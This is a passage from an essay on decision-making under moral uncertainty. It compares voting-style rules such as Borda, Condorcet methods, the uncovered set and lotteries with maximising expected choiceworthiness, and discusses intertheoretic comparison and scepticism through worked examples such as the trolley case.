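| C | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 0.85 |

Jason hires B, and there is no dictator. In the judge's case, a retrial scores highest, with 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting. If theories rank some options equally, MacAskill and his co-authors score each option by subtracting the number of options ranked above it from the number ranked below it, so that each theory's scores still add up to the same total. Without ties, both methods give the same result.

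The rule violates the independence condition. Suppose the qualifications view swapped its bottom two options, ranking A above C. No theory would have changed its ranking of A against B, but A would gain 0.35 points and win with 1.40 to B's 1.10.

The result also changes if C withdraws. A then has 0.65 points and B has 0.35, so Jason should hire A. He would have hired B only because C, who came last, was also an option.

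This instability violates contraction consistency, one of the axioms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for expected utility theory. The axiom requires that an option that is permissible in one set also be permissible in any smaller set that contains it. No rule that follows the majority when there are only two options can meet this condition in Jason's case. If the rule permits A when all three have applied, it must still permit A when only A and C have, but the majority favours C. Permitting B fails in the same way because the majority favours A over B, and permitting C fails because the majority favours B over C. The Borda rule, My Favourite Option and every Condorcet method follow the majority when there are two options. My Favourite Theory avoids the problem because it can go against the majority, as it does when it selects A over C with a credence of only 0.40 in favour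 of A.

### The case for Borda over majority methods

Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which choose the option that beats every other one in pairwise comparisons, if one exists. MacAskill and colleagues compare these methods with the Borda rule using a tennis tournament. One player narrowly wins every match, and another loses narrowly to her but beats everyone else easily. A Condorcet method gives the title to the first player, while the Borda rule gives it to the second, who won the most points overall. They don't think it is obvious which method is right.

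Their argument for Borda rests on a condition they call Updating Consistency. Suppose a rule and some theory both rank one option above another. If the agent then becomes more confident in that theory and reduces her other credences in proportion, the rule should still rank the options in that order. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill gave this condition as his key reason for preferring the Borda rule to other voting systems.

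The Borda rule meets this condition because, after the change, an option's score is a weighted average of its old score and the score it gets from the favoured theory. An option that scores higher than another on both therefore has a higher average.

Condorcet methods need a way to choose when the majorities form a cycle. A popular one, the Simpson–Kramer method, chooses the option whose largest defeat is smallest, where the size of a defeat is the credence against the option minus the credence for it. In Jason's case, the largest defeats are 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for C, so he hires A.

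The method can violate Updating Consistency when there are four options. MacAskill and colleagues describe a military commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, bomb an ammunition factory, make no advance attack, or give her soldiers much heavier weapons. The five views below differ over whose deaths count and whether she may kill people as a means. She then hears new arguments for the strictest view.

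| View | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | Hospital, factory, no attack, weapons |
| Partial consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | Weapons, hospital, factory, no attack |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | Weapons, hospital, no attack, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | Factory, no attack, weapons, hospital |
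| Strict non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | No attack, weapons, factory, hospital |

Before the commander hears the arguments, heavier weapons have the smallest heaviest defeat, 4/16, so she chooses them. Afterwards their heaviest defeat is 8/20, and she switches to bombing the factory, which has the smallest, 2/20. She has become more confident in the strict view but now chooses an option that it ranks lower. Under the Borda rule, she switches from the hospital to heavier weapons, which the strict view ranks higher.

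Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that all Condorcet methods that pick a single winner have this fault when there are at least four options.

This is a good argument against those methods, but it doesn't single out the Borda rule. My Favourite Theory also meets Updating Consistency, because more credence in a theory either leaves the favourite unchanged or makes that theory the favourite. My Favourite Option meets it too. MacAskill and his co-authors rely on cases such as the judge's to exclude these rules, but the Borda rule can conflict with their intuitions about such cases. They gave Jason credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. They reasoned that because each applicant appears once in each position, the ranking with the highest credence should prevail, and C should get the job. The Borda rule also selects C. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, each applicant still appears once in each position,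 so the same reasoning favours A, but the Borda rule selects B. Someone who found the reasoning compelling has to give up either it or the rule.

### Are the steps in a ranking equal?

Tarsney objects that the Borda rule treats ordinal theories as if they were cardinal. It gives an option third from the bottom twice as many points as an option second from the bottom. In an election, these points may be a fair approximation, since voters' preferences differ in strength and a candidate's position in a voter's ranking is some evidence of that strength. But if a moral theory only ranks options, it has no strengths of preference for the points to approximate.

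The spacing affects who gets the job. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a last place 0 and a middle place s. Then A scores 0.40 + 0.25s, B scores 0.35 + 0.40s, and C always scores less than B. A wins if s is below 1/3, and B wins if it is above 1/3. The Borda rule sets s at 1/2, but nothing in any of the three views supports that value over 1/4.

A theorem by H. Peyton Young offers a justification for the equal spacing. A condition called Cancellation requires a rule to rank all the options equally if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. Among scoring rules, which award points by position, only the Borda rule meets this condition. For example, suppose first place earns 1 point, second place s and third place 0. If an agent has credence 0.5 in the ranking A-B-C and 0.5 in its reverse, A and C each score 0.5 and B scores s, so the three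 are equal only if s is 1/2.

One might reply that a cautious agent should choose B, since it is certain not to be the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues answer that they take risk neutrality as the default when theories measure choiceworthiness, so they should do the same when theories only rank options. But a risk-neutral person treats a gain as balancing an equal loss. To apply this to B, she would have to assume that the step from A to B equals the step from B to C, which Tarsney questions.

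Tarsney extends this objection to the treatment of ties. In his thesis, MacAskill rescaled each theory's Borda scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Tarsney points out that a ranking has no variance until somebody assigns it numbers and chooses how far apart to space them.

A defender can describe the rule without mentioning spacing. An option's Borda score is the sum, over its rivals, of the agent's credence that it is better than that rival. B's 1.10 is 0.35 for the comparison with A plus 0.75 for the comparison with C. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, describes the rule this way, as giving equal weight to every comparison. On this description, the rule assumes that all rivals on the list deserve equal weight, rather than anything about the size of a step. Whether they do depends on how the agent draws up the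 list.

### Counting options

Suppose A could start work this Monday or next Monday, and every view slightly favours this Monday. If Jason lists the later date as a separate option, A gets the job instead of B, which nobody would expect. Hiring A this Monday then scores 2.05, hiring B and hiring C score 1.45 each, and hiring A next Monday scores 1.05. If he lists two later starting dates for C instead, C wins with 2.85 points to B's 2.60. Jason can therefore make any of the three applicants win by changing how finely he describes the options, without changing his credences or any theory's ranking of the applicants.

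Nehring calls this sensitivity to near-duplicates and plainly inferior options implausible and a severe problem. He proposes replacing the equal weights with weights that depend on the rankings.

MacAskill solves this by giving each option a measure, or share of the space of all possible options, and counting shares instead of options. Splitting an option also splits its share. Suppose each applicant has a share of 1/3, and an option's score on a theory is the total share ranked below it minus the total share ranked above it. If no view favours either starting date, listing A once with each date leaves the result unchanged, and B still wins.

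But if every view prefers the earlier date, hiring A on that date gains the later date's share on every view. A was only 1/30 behind B on this scale, so A overtakes B if the later date has more than a tenth of A's share. Jason would therefore need to know how much of the space of possible hirings next Monday takes up.

In 2019, Tarsney developed the broader objection that there may be no natural measure that keeps irrelevant facts from affecting the result. For example, we could base an option's share on how many ways there are to carry it out. Hiring an applicant who can start on any day would then get a larger share than hiring one who can start only on Monday, and this could decide who gets the job even if no moral view treats start dates as relevant. To choose a measure that avoids such results, we would have to judge which differences between options matter morally, which is part of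 what the agent is unsure about.

### The uncovered set

As an alternative, he proposed a Condorcet method called the uncovered set. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. The rule permits every option that no other option covers.

In the judge's case, a retrial beats both convicting and acquitting, and nothing beats a retrial. It therefore covers the other two options and is the only permissible one. The rule gets this result without awarding points. Adding a later starting date for A also doesn't affect Jason's choice among the applicants. Hiring A this Monday covers hiring A next Monday, so the rule excludes the later date and treats the other options as before.

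It also handles the commander's change of mind better. At first it permits bombing the hospital, bombing the factory and using heavier weapons. When she becomes more confident in the strict view, it stops permitting bombing the factory and permits making no advance attack instead. This change is in the right direction, because the strict view ranks no attack first and bombing the factory third. Moulin's result concerns methods that select one winner, so a rule that may permit several options can mostly avoid the objection based on it.

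The rule sometimes gives very little guidance. In Jason's case, A beats B but loses to C, and C does not beat B, so A does not cover B. For the same reason, B does not cover C and C does not cover A, so all three applicants are permissible. If C withdraws, only A is permissible. The rule therefore also violates contraction consistency, because it first permits Jason to hire B and then forbids it once C, whom he did not have to hire, is unavailable.

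This answer may be reasonable, because if all Jason has is three rankings that run in a circle, perhaps nothing favours one applicant over the others. But his credences are not symmetrical. He is most confident in the view that ranks A first, and C loses to B by much more than A loses to C. The uncovered set depends only on which option has the majority, not on the majority's size. Jason could use the sizes to choose among the permitted applicants, but he would need another rule to do so, and the Simpson–Kramer method would select A while the Borda rule would select B.

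### Choosing between two options at a time

All these methods, apart from My Favourite Theory, follow the majority whenever Jason faces only two options, which exposes him to a value pump. Suppose he has provisionally hired A, and the agency that handles the paperwork offers to replace her with C for a small fee. On every moral view, the fee is a loss, but too small to change the ranking of the applicants. Jason accepts because his credence that C is better than A is 0.60. For another small fee, the agency then offers to replace C with B, and he accepts because his credence that B is better is 0.75. Finally, it offers to replace B with A for a third fee, and he accepts because his credence that A is better is 0.65. He ends up with A again but has paid three fees, which is worse on every view than keeping A from the start.

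If he had foreseen the offers, he could have compared whole plans and rejected any that left him with A and less money. But foresight doesn't always help. With two theories and two options, majority rule gives the same advice as My Favourite Theory, so it leads to the same inferior plan in Gustafsson's case of the new moral argument.

### Drawing lots

If the rankings don't determine a choice, an agent could leave it to chance. In *Doing the best one can* (2012), Ittay Nissan-Rozen considered agents who can't identify their best option because they can't assign exact degrees of moral value to their options without being arbitrary. He argued that using a lottery is sometimes the only rational thing for such an agent to do if she is morally motivated. People usually justify lotteries as fair, for instance when several patients have an equal claim to one organ. His justification rests on the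 agent's uncertainty instead, so it could apply even when nobody has a claim.

Tarsney lists the proposal among the rules that philosophers have borrowed from voting theory, which includes more than one lottery. In the simplest, the agent picks a theory at random, with a chance equal to their credence in it, and follows that theory. Jason would hire A with a chance of 0.40, B with 0.35 and C with 0.25, so each theory could decide the outcome but none is certain to. Listing another starting date for A would not change these chances, because if the lottery picked the theory that ranks A first, Jason would hire A on whichever date that theory ranks higher.

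Another, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, sets the chances so that no single option has a majority over the lottery on average. For Jason the chances are 0.50 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.30 for C. A's margin over B is 0.30 and B's margin over C is 0.50, so the lottery's average margin over B is 0.50 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 0. Its average margins over A and C are also 0.

B is more likely than C to get the job in the first lottery and less likely in the second. So an agent who uses a lottery to avoid choosing arbitrarily between options may still have to choose arbitrarily between lotteries. She must also be willing to act on the result. If the lottery picks C, Jason's credence that B is the better choice is still 0.75, because he has learned nothing about ethics from the draw.

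The judge faces a worse version of this problem. If she picks a theory at random, she has a 0.35 chance of convicting a man she believes is innocent. A maximal lottery avoids this because a retrial beats both alternatives and so gets all the probability. But some moral views may also condemn deciding a verdict by lot, whatever the result. The lottery is then another option for the theories to rank, and the agent needs a rule for deciding whether to hold it.

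### When theories offer more than a ranking

So far the theories have only ranked the options. If they also measure how much better one option is than another, a rule that uses only the rankings can miss an obvious compromise. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally credible theories.

| Option | First theory (0.5) | Second theory (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
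| C | 0 | 100 |

The two rankings are exact opposites, so the Borda rule gives every option 1 point, and the uncovered set permits all three. Picking a theory at random leads to A or C, never to B. Yet on each theory, B falls short of the best option by only a tenth of the distance between the best and the worst. This comparison uses only distances within each theory, so it doesn't require knowing how to convert one theory's units into the other's.

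## What does it cost to combine theories by how much better they say an option is?

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the best-known rule that uses the size of the differences between options. The agent chooses the option for which this credence-weighted sum is highest:

expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × c₁(A) + p₂ × c₂(A) + … + pₙ × cₙ(A)

Here p₁ is her credence in the first theory and c₁(A) is A's choiceworthiness on that theory. In the example of two equally credible theories with opposite rankings, A, B and C scored 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. If we take these scores at face value, B gets 49.5 and C gets 50, so MEC selects C, even though B looked like the obvious compromise.

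The face values are misleading because the example doesn't specify that the two theories' units are the same size. If one unit on the second theory is worth r units on the first, B beats A whenever r is above 1/90, and B beats C whenever r is below 9/10. MEC therefore selects B, the compromise, over a wide range of exchange rates, but the agent has to know that the true rate is in that range.

### The case for MEC

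One argument for MEC is that we should treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty. Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that people don't use different decision theories for uncertainty about the weather, elections and financial markets. If maximising expected value is right in these cases, it should also be right for morality unless someone can show a relevant difference.

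The rule also accounts for stakes, which My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option ignore. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, describe a diner whose meat meal gives her 10 units of welfare and reduces the animal's welfare by 100. She has credence 0.8 that only human welfare counts and 0.2 that animal welfare counts equally. Eating the meal has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 100) = −10, and abstaining has 0, so she should abstain. Eating would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if her credence in the second view were below 0.1.

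The argument from parity assumes the expected-value rule for factual risk, and anyone who rejects the rule there will reject it for morality as well. Moral uncertainty also differs from factual risk in that rival moral theories may share no scale, as Sepielli noted. The diner avoids this problem because both of her views count welfare, and it seems natural to use the same unit for each.

### The trolley case

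A runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent pushes a man into its path, which will kill him. She has credence 0.5 in utilitarianism and 0.5 in a deontological view on which killing is wrong even when it saves more lives. Let refusing to push score 0 on both. Pushing scores +4 on utilitarianism, for five lives saved and one lost, and −k on the deontological view, where k is positive.

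The expected choiceworthiness of pushing is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × k, so under MEC she should push only if k is below 4. The threshold would be 36 if her credence in utilitarianism were 0.9, and 1 if it were 0.2. Her credences determine the threshold, but they don't help her find k.

Neither theory supplies a value for k. The deontological view might imply that killing is a hundred times as wrong as breaking a promise, so breaking a promise would score −k/100. But that ratio doesn't compare either wrong with the lives that utilitarians count.

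The problem remains even when theories also rank gambles. Suppose a theory ranks an even chance of the best and worst of three outcomes level with a guarantee of the middle one. The middle outcome is then halfway between the other two on that theory's scale. Such comparisons can fix the ratio between any two differences within the theory, but they don't fix the scale's unit. MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument and credit it to Nissan-Rozen.

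The choice of unit can change which option comes out best even when the stakes look very lopsided. Makins describes a lottery winner who wants to give away her money. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving it to an effective malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving it to her family scores 10. She has credence 0.6 in a view that favours family, on which the charity scores 40 and her family scores 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family. But if we divide the impartial view's scores by anything above 33, giving to her family has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

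### Why measuring isn't enough

Cardinal theories supply more than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that they still don't free an agent from Arrow's theorem unless she can compare their units.

Suppose a rule uses each theory's scores, and its verdict between X and Y depends only on the scores of X and Y. Suppose also that the theories are incomparable, so rescaling any one of them separately must not change the verdict. If a theory scores X at 7 and Y at 3, we can subtract 3 and divide by 4 to get 1 and 0. If it scores them at 900 and 2, we can subtract 2 and divide by 898 to get 1 and 0 again. The rule must therefore treat the two cases alike. It can use only the fact that the theory scores X above Y, which makes it an ordinal rule, so Arrow's proof applies.

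If the theories' units are comparable, however, we can still add a different constant to each theory's scores, but we must multiply all the theories' scores by the same positive number. The constants don't affect the gap between two options, and the common multiplier multiplies every gap by the same factor, so the same option still has the higher weighted sum. In the trolley case, multiplying everything by 10 gives +40 and −10k, and the threshold for k is still 4. A weighted sum with positive weights also satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions, and it makes no theory a dictator.

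MEC therefore needs units that are comparable across theories, but not a shared zero point. The alternative is to give up independence and set each theory's unit by its scores for the other options, as rules that rescale theories by their range or variance do.

### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

Sen's result leaves weighted sums available. A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining people's welfare implies that, on certain assumptions, an agent has to use one. Hänni and Popper apply it to moral theories. They assume a finite set of outcomes and three conditions:

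- each theory's ranking of gambles over those outcomes satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the agent's own ranking satisfies them too;
- if one gamble is at least as good as another on every theory, the agent ranks it at least as high.

The agent's score for each outcome must then equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with no negative weights.

In rough outline, the argument starts with two gambles that have the same scores on every theory. Each is at least as good as the other on every theory, so by the third condition the agent must rank them equally. Her score for a gamble can therefore depend only on the theories' scores for it. By the first two conditions, an even chance of two outcomes gets the average of their scores, both on each theory's scale and on the agent's own. This averaging always holds only if her score is a weighted sum of the theories'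 scores, plus a constant. No weight can be negative, because an improvement on some theory would then count against an option, which the third condition rules out.

The theorem doesn't involve credences or determine how large the weights should be. If an agent gives her favourite theory a weight of 1 and all the others 0, she satisfies every condition while following My Favourite Theory. MEC also satisfies them, as do countless other rules. Hänni and Popper note that as long as every theory has some credence, we can describe any of these rules as MEC by dividing each theory's weight by its credence and treating the result as an exchange rate. So the theorem supports MEC's form but doesn't determine the value of k in the trolley case.

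It does constrain her choices taken together. Suppose pushing scores −k on the deontological view, however many people it saves. The agent refuses to push to save five people, but says she would push to save only four. With equal credences, her refusal implies that k is at least 4, and her willingness implies that it is at most 3. No pair of positive weights fits both choices. This constraint applies only while her credences stay fixed, since the theorem doesn't determine how the weights should change when she hears a new argument.

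The premises also exclude many moral theories. Some, such as a list of commandments, don't rank gambles. Others rank them in a way that violates the axioms, such as the theory that one should always choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best.

### Looking for common ground

If a theory doesn't fix its own unit of value, two theories might get a common unit from something they agree on. Jacob Ross suggested finding two options whose difference in value is not in dispute, and using that difference as the unit for both theories. But it is hard to say when theories agree about a difference. Sepielli once proposed that if the ratio of the difference in value between A and B to the difference between B and C is the same on both theories, we should count the difference between A and B as equally large on both.

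MacAskill and colleagues show that the test leads to contradictions. Suppose the value of a life is the number of years lived on utilitarianism, and the square root of that number on a prioritarian theory. Annie and Betty are the same age, and each will live another nine years if saved. On both theories, saving the second person adds exactly as much value as saving the first, so the theories pass the test. But the exchange rate between the theories depends on the women's age.

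| Age now | Age at death if saved | Gain on utilitarianism | Gain on prioritarianism | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 | 9 | 8.54 − 8 = 0.54 | about 16.5 |

Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this objection. He also briefly suggested that certain standard acts could define the unit, as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. For example, the unit might be the difference in value between listening to music and killing for fun. But this difference will not be the same for an egoist as for a utilitarian. The same problem arises even with the choice between drinking a cup of tea and carrying on with one's work, because the pleasure of the tea always adds the same amount of value on total utilitarianism, but adds less on average utilitarianism the more people there are.

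Tarsney looks for agreement between theories about kinds of reasons rather than about particular options. If one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, he thinks we should assume, other things being equal, that reasons to promote beauty are equally strong in both theories. This is the most natural account of cases like the diner's, where two views differ only about who or what matters.

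Assuming that shared values have the same worth on every theory can lead to a contradiction when several theories overlap. MacAskill and colleagues describe three such theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If a unit of pleasure is worth 1 on the first theory, then a unit of knowledge is worth 1, a unit of beauty is worth 1, and a unit of pleasure on the third theory is worth only 1/2. But the assumption requires pleasure to have the same worth on the first and third theories.

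Tarsney answers that the assumption holds only by default. If pleasure trades off differently on the third theory, the agent should have some belief that explains why pleasure or beauty matters more or less on that theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that agents need any such beliefs about how theories compare. This reply seems right against the sceptic, but Tarsney's account still explains how an agent who already believes that beauty matters equally on both theories can use that belief.

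A third theory can sometimes make two others comparable even if they have nothing in common. In another of their examples, Abel doesn't know whether only pleasure is valuable, only accomplishment is, or both are. But he is sure how he would weigh them if both were valuable, so he can use those weights to compare the pleasure-only theory with the accomplishment-only theory. Tarsney also defends this kind of comparison. Beth considers the same three theories but is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both were valuable, so she can't compare the other two theories this way. Two people can therefore be unsure between the same two theories, yet only one of them may be able to apply MEC.

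Common ground can give k a value in the trolley case if the deontological view is not absolute. Suppose that on this view, killing someone is ten times as bad as letting someone die. Pushing kills one person and prevents five deaths.

| What the two theories have in common | Badness of killing | Badness of letting die | Score for pushing | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The badness of letting one person die | 10 | 1 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 |
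| The badness of killing one person | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

With equal credences, the agent should refuse to push if k is 5 and should push if k is 0.5. Utilitarianism holds that killing and letting die are equally bad, so the deontological view can agree with it about how bad one of them is, but not both. To choose, the agent would have to know whether the deontologist thinks killing is worse than utilitarians think it is, or that letting die is less bad.

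### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues would treat the versions with k = 5 and k = 0.5 as distinct theories. The versions agree about every ranking and about the ratio between any two differences in value, but everything matters ten times as much on the first. MacAskill and colleagues would therefore call the first an amplified version of the second.

To show that this idea makes sense, they describe Sophie, who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' because of her relationship with them. She now thinks that everyone's welfare matters equally, and she could have reached this view in two ways. She might have decided that relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she might have decided that she stands in a morally important relationship to all human beings, so strangers matter more than she thought. Both views rank options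 the same way, but disappointment would be a fitting response to the first and a new sense of connection with strangers to the second.

One theory can amplify another only if there is a scale that belongs to neither. MacAskill and colleagues model this scale on the metaphysics of mass. Comparativists hold that facts about which objects are heavier than others are fundamental, and that an object has a mass of 4 kilograms because of these facts. Absolutists hold that each object has its own mass, and that the comparisons follow from this. If everything were twice as massive, all the comparisons would be the same, so only absolutists can easily explain how that world would differ from ours.

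They propose an absolutist view of choiceworthiness. Each option has some intrinsic amount of it, as an object has a mass, and these amounts exist whether or not any option has them. The same amounts can therefore describe how choiceworthy options would be if utilitarianism were true and if deontology were true. Saying that more is at stake on one theory than on another means that the options would differ more in choiceworthiness if the first were true than if the second were.

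The agent in the trolley case no longer needs to know k, because she can divide her credence in deontology among versions with different values of k, just as she divides her credence between deontology and utilitarianism. If she has credence 0.25 in k = 5 and 0.25 in k = 0.5, pushing has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and she should push. But one form of the problem of fanaticism arises if she moves even 0.01 of her credence to a version with k = 1,000. This version alone subtracts 10, so she should refuse to push.

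This account covers any theory with an interval scale, so it applies much more widely than common ground does. But it also assumes much more, because an agent has to believe that options have an abstract property, choiceworthiness, that comes in amounts. Many people who hold moral views don't believe this. Tarsney objected that even if options do have this property, it doesn't follow that every theory the agent has credence in ascribes it to them.

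Even if the scale exists, the agent still has to decide where each theory belongs on it. MacAskill and colleagues think we have intuitions about this. For example, they say it would be absurd to put much credence in a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. Excluding a factor of a million is easy, but the agent on the bridge needs to distinguish 5 from 0.5. Evidence about how people should act can't help her, because both versions give the same verdicts. She has to rely on less direct signs, such as what makes killing wrong on each version or how she would feel if she came to accept it. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge not knowing which of these signs explain how theories compare and which merely follow from it.

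Sepielli has suggested a more familiar scale, the strength of an agent's disposition to blame people. MacAskill and colleagues object that if a theory were true, an agent might blame people less simply because its truth depressed her. They think the amount of blame that would be fitting is a better scale. But it is then unclear what would make an act exactly twice as blameworthy on one theory as another act is on a different theory.

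### Starting from verdicts about what to do

An agent could work out the exchange rate between theories from her verdicts about particular cases, rather than the other way round. Suppose Kate has credence 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her income to relieve extreme poverty, and 0.8 in the common-sense view that she may spend it on herself. If she ought to give, then MEC implies that the difference between giving and spending is at least four times as large on Singer's view as on common sense. If spending would be appropriate were her credence in Singer's view only 0.05, the difference is at most 19 times as large. She can then apply this range to cases where she has no clear intuition.

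Ross proposed that facts about appropriate choices make such comparisons true. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this gets the explanation backwards. They argue that the only reason we think Kate should give is that we can already see that much more is at stake if Singer is right.

Stefan Riedener defends a version of the idea, which he calls constructivism. He holds that comparisons between theories result from ideally reasonable deliberation about what to do given one's uncertainty, and don't exist independently of morally uncertain agents. The objection assumes that there was already a fact about the stakes for Kate to see, which constructivism denies. Constructivism also avoids the abstract amounts of choiceworthiness that a universal scale requires.

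Constructivism can compare any two theories as long as reasonable deliberation favours some choices over others when someone is uncertain between them. It must assume that the norms of deliberation are demanding enough to settle those choices. If two people could both deliberate perfectly well and still disagree about whether to push the man off the bridge, they would construct different values of k, and neither would be mistaken.

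### Doing without theories

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that an agent can maximise expected choiceworthiness without dividing her credence among theories. The agent can instead have credences about how choiceworthy each option is, whatever the reason. She multiplies each possible value by her credence in it and adds the results. If she has credence 0.5 that pushing the man is better than refusing by 4 units and credence 0.5 that it is worse by 6, pushing scores −1 relative to refusing, so she should refuse.

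This suits the way people often think, since few could state a complete moral theory. It also avoids asking how units of utilitarianism convert into units of deontology. But Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that comparisons of value need justifying even when they aren't comparisons between theories. The agent still needs some reason for thinking that pushing might be worse by 6 units rather than 3. If the figure were 3, pushing would score 0.5 and she should do it. Aboodi nevertheless thinks that agents can use Carr's method in practice.

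In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr calls the lack of a common unit the "easy problem" and assumes that some solution to it will work. The hard problem is that an agent may also have credence in a theory that only ranks options. Suppose one theory scores two options at −83 and 23, while another only ranks the first above the second. The second theory has no scores to average, and inventing them would misrepresent it. Reducing the first theory's scores to a ranking would discard information that matters on that theory.

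Carr doubts that many credible theories are purely ordinal. Suppose a theory ranks giving $5,000 to a malaria charity first, giving $4,999 second, and bombing a school third. The theory would be absurd if it did not also place the second option much closer to the first than to the third. A credible theory might still lack precise numbers. Carr suggests representing such a theory with a range, much as Chile's latitude is best given as a range.

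An imprecise comparison can be enough for many decisions. In the trolley case, suppose it is indeterminate where k lies between 0.5 and 5. With equal credences, the expected choiceworthiness of pushing falls from 1.75 when k is 0.5 to −0.5 when k is 5, so the calculation doesn't settle what to do. But if the agent's credence in utilitarianism is 0.6, she should push if k is below 6, which is true across the whole range. If her credence is 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.44, so she should refuse wherever in the range k lies.

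The less precisely the theories determine how much better one option is than another, the less guidance the agent gets. If a theory gives only a ranking, those differences could be any size, and most rules for imprecise values then forbid an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Carr accepts this and suggests that if such a verdict seems too permissive, the theory probably gives more than a ranking.

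### Asking what the agent would want

Makins traces the whole problem to MEC's use of numbers that belong to moral theories, whereas ordinary decision theory uses the agent's own preferences. Makins proposes that, for each theory, the agent should ask how much she would desire an option, supposing that the theory were true. The agent then multiplies each of these "suppositional desires" by her credence in the corresponding theory and adds up the results.

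Say the agent on the bridge prefers pushing to refusing with a strength of 3 on the supposition that utilitarianism is true, and prefers refusing with a strength of 7 on the supposition that deontology is true. If she gives each theory a credence of 0.5, the expected desirability of pushing relative to refusing is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2, so she should refuse. She doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories because both numbers measure the strength of her own desires.

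This proposal applies to every theory that an agent can imagine to be true. The Ten Commandments don't assign a value to lying or even rank sins, but an agent can suppose that lying is forbidden and consider how much she would then want to tell a friend the truth about his terrible singing.

The proposal assumes that we can compare the strength of desires across suppositions. Richard Bradley denies this, arguing that a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and that evaluations from different standpoints are not comparable. Makins replies that we make such comparisons easily when the supposition is factual, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. We also compare beliefs under different suppositions, for instance when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

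The greater difficulty is interpreting the numbers for a person who cares only about acting rightly. The strength of her desires would have to match how much was at stake on each theory, and to know that she would need the comparison that nobody has been able to supply. Makins's answer depends on treating the question as one about instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue the aims they have. On that conception, it isn't irrational to care less about morality than other people do, or to be less moved by a theory whose demands are extreme. Two agents with the same credences and different desires can then rationally act differently. That is an attractive result for a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn how seriously to take a moral risk, because the answer depends on how seriously she already takes it.

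### The case for scepticism

Gracely and other sceptics conclude from these difficulties that the comparisons don't exist. One reason is the arbitrary unit argument. Another, which Makins calls the "Reference Problem", is that different theories may be about different quantities. A utilitarian and a deontologist both use the word "wrong", but one is describing lost welfare and the other a violation of someone's rights. Neither theory has terms for the other's quantity, and no third theory has the authority to convert between them.

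Sceptics can also point to closely related theories. A prioritarian may give the badly-off more weight than a utilitarian does, or give the well-off less, and nothing in her theory determines which. If we cannot compare even these two theories, it seems unlikely that we can compare utilitarianism with virtue ethics.

MacAskill and colleagues respond with comparisons that seem perfectly clear. If animals have rights like ours, killing them is a much more serious wrong than it is if common-sense morality is true. We also say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it an abomination, which compares how strong a reason is in two people's moral views. A sceptic might say the second remark is only about rank, and that perhaps Jane ranks extramarital sex below lying while James ranks it above. But this can't explain why the diner may reasonably give up chicken although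 she thinks eating it is probably slightly better. Her reason is the size of the possible wrong, which a ranking doesn't measure.

These examples count against the view that all comparisons between theories are meaningless, and so against the general form of the arbitrary unit argument. They don't show what makes the comparisons true, and most involve outlooks that differ on a single issue. A more modest sceptic can accept the examples and still deny that there is any fact about k.

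Nicolas Côté objects to MEC on different grounds in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023). Côté argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined even on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any account of how to decide under moral uncertainty will have pathological results. Gracely's scepticism leaves an agent free to follow the most defensible theory, but if Côté's argument succeeds, that policy will have pathological results too.

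## Can theories be given equal say by rescaling their values?

An agent who cannot find an exchange rate between two theories, either in their content or on a universal scale, could still set one by rescaling each theory's scores with a standard procedure. She could then maximise expected choiceworthiness as if the new units matched. Economists face the same problem when they compare the strength of different people's preferences. Alice's choices may show that she prefers coffee to tea, but they don't show whether her preference is stronger than Bob's for beer over vodka.

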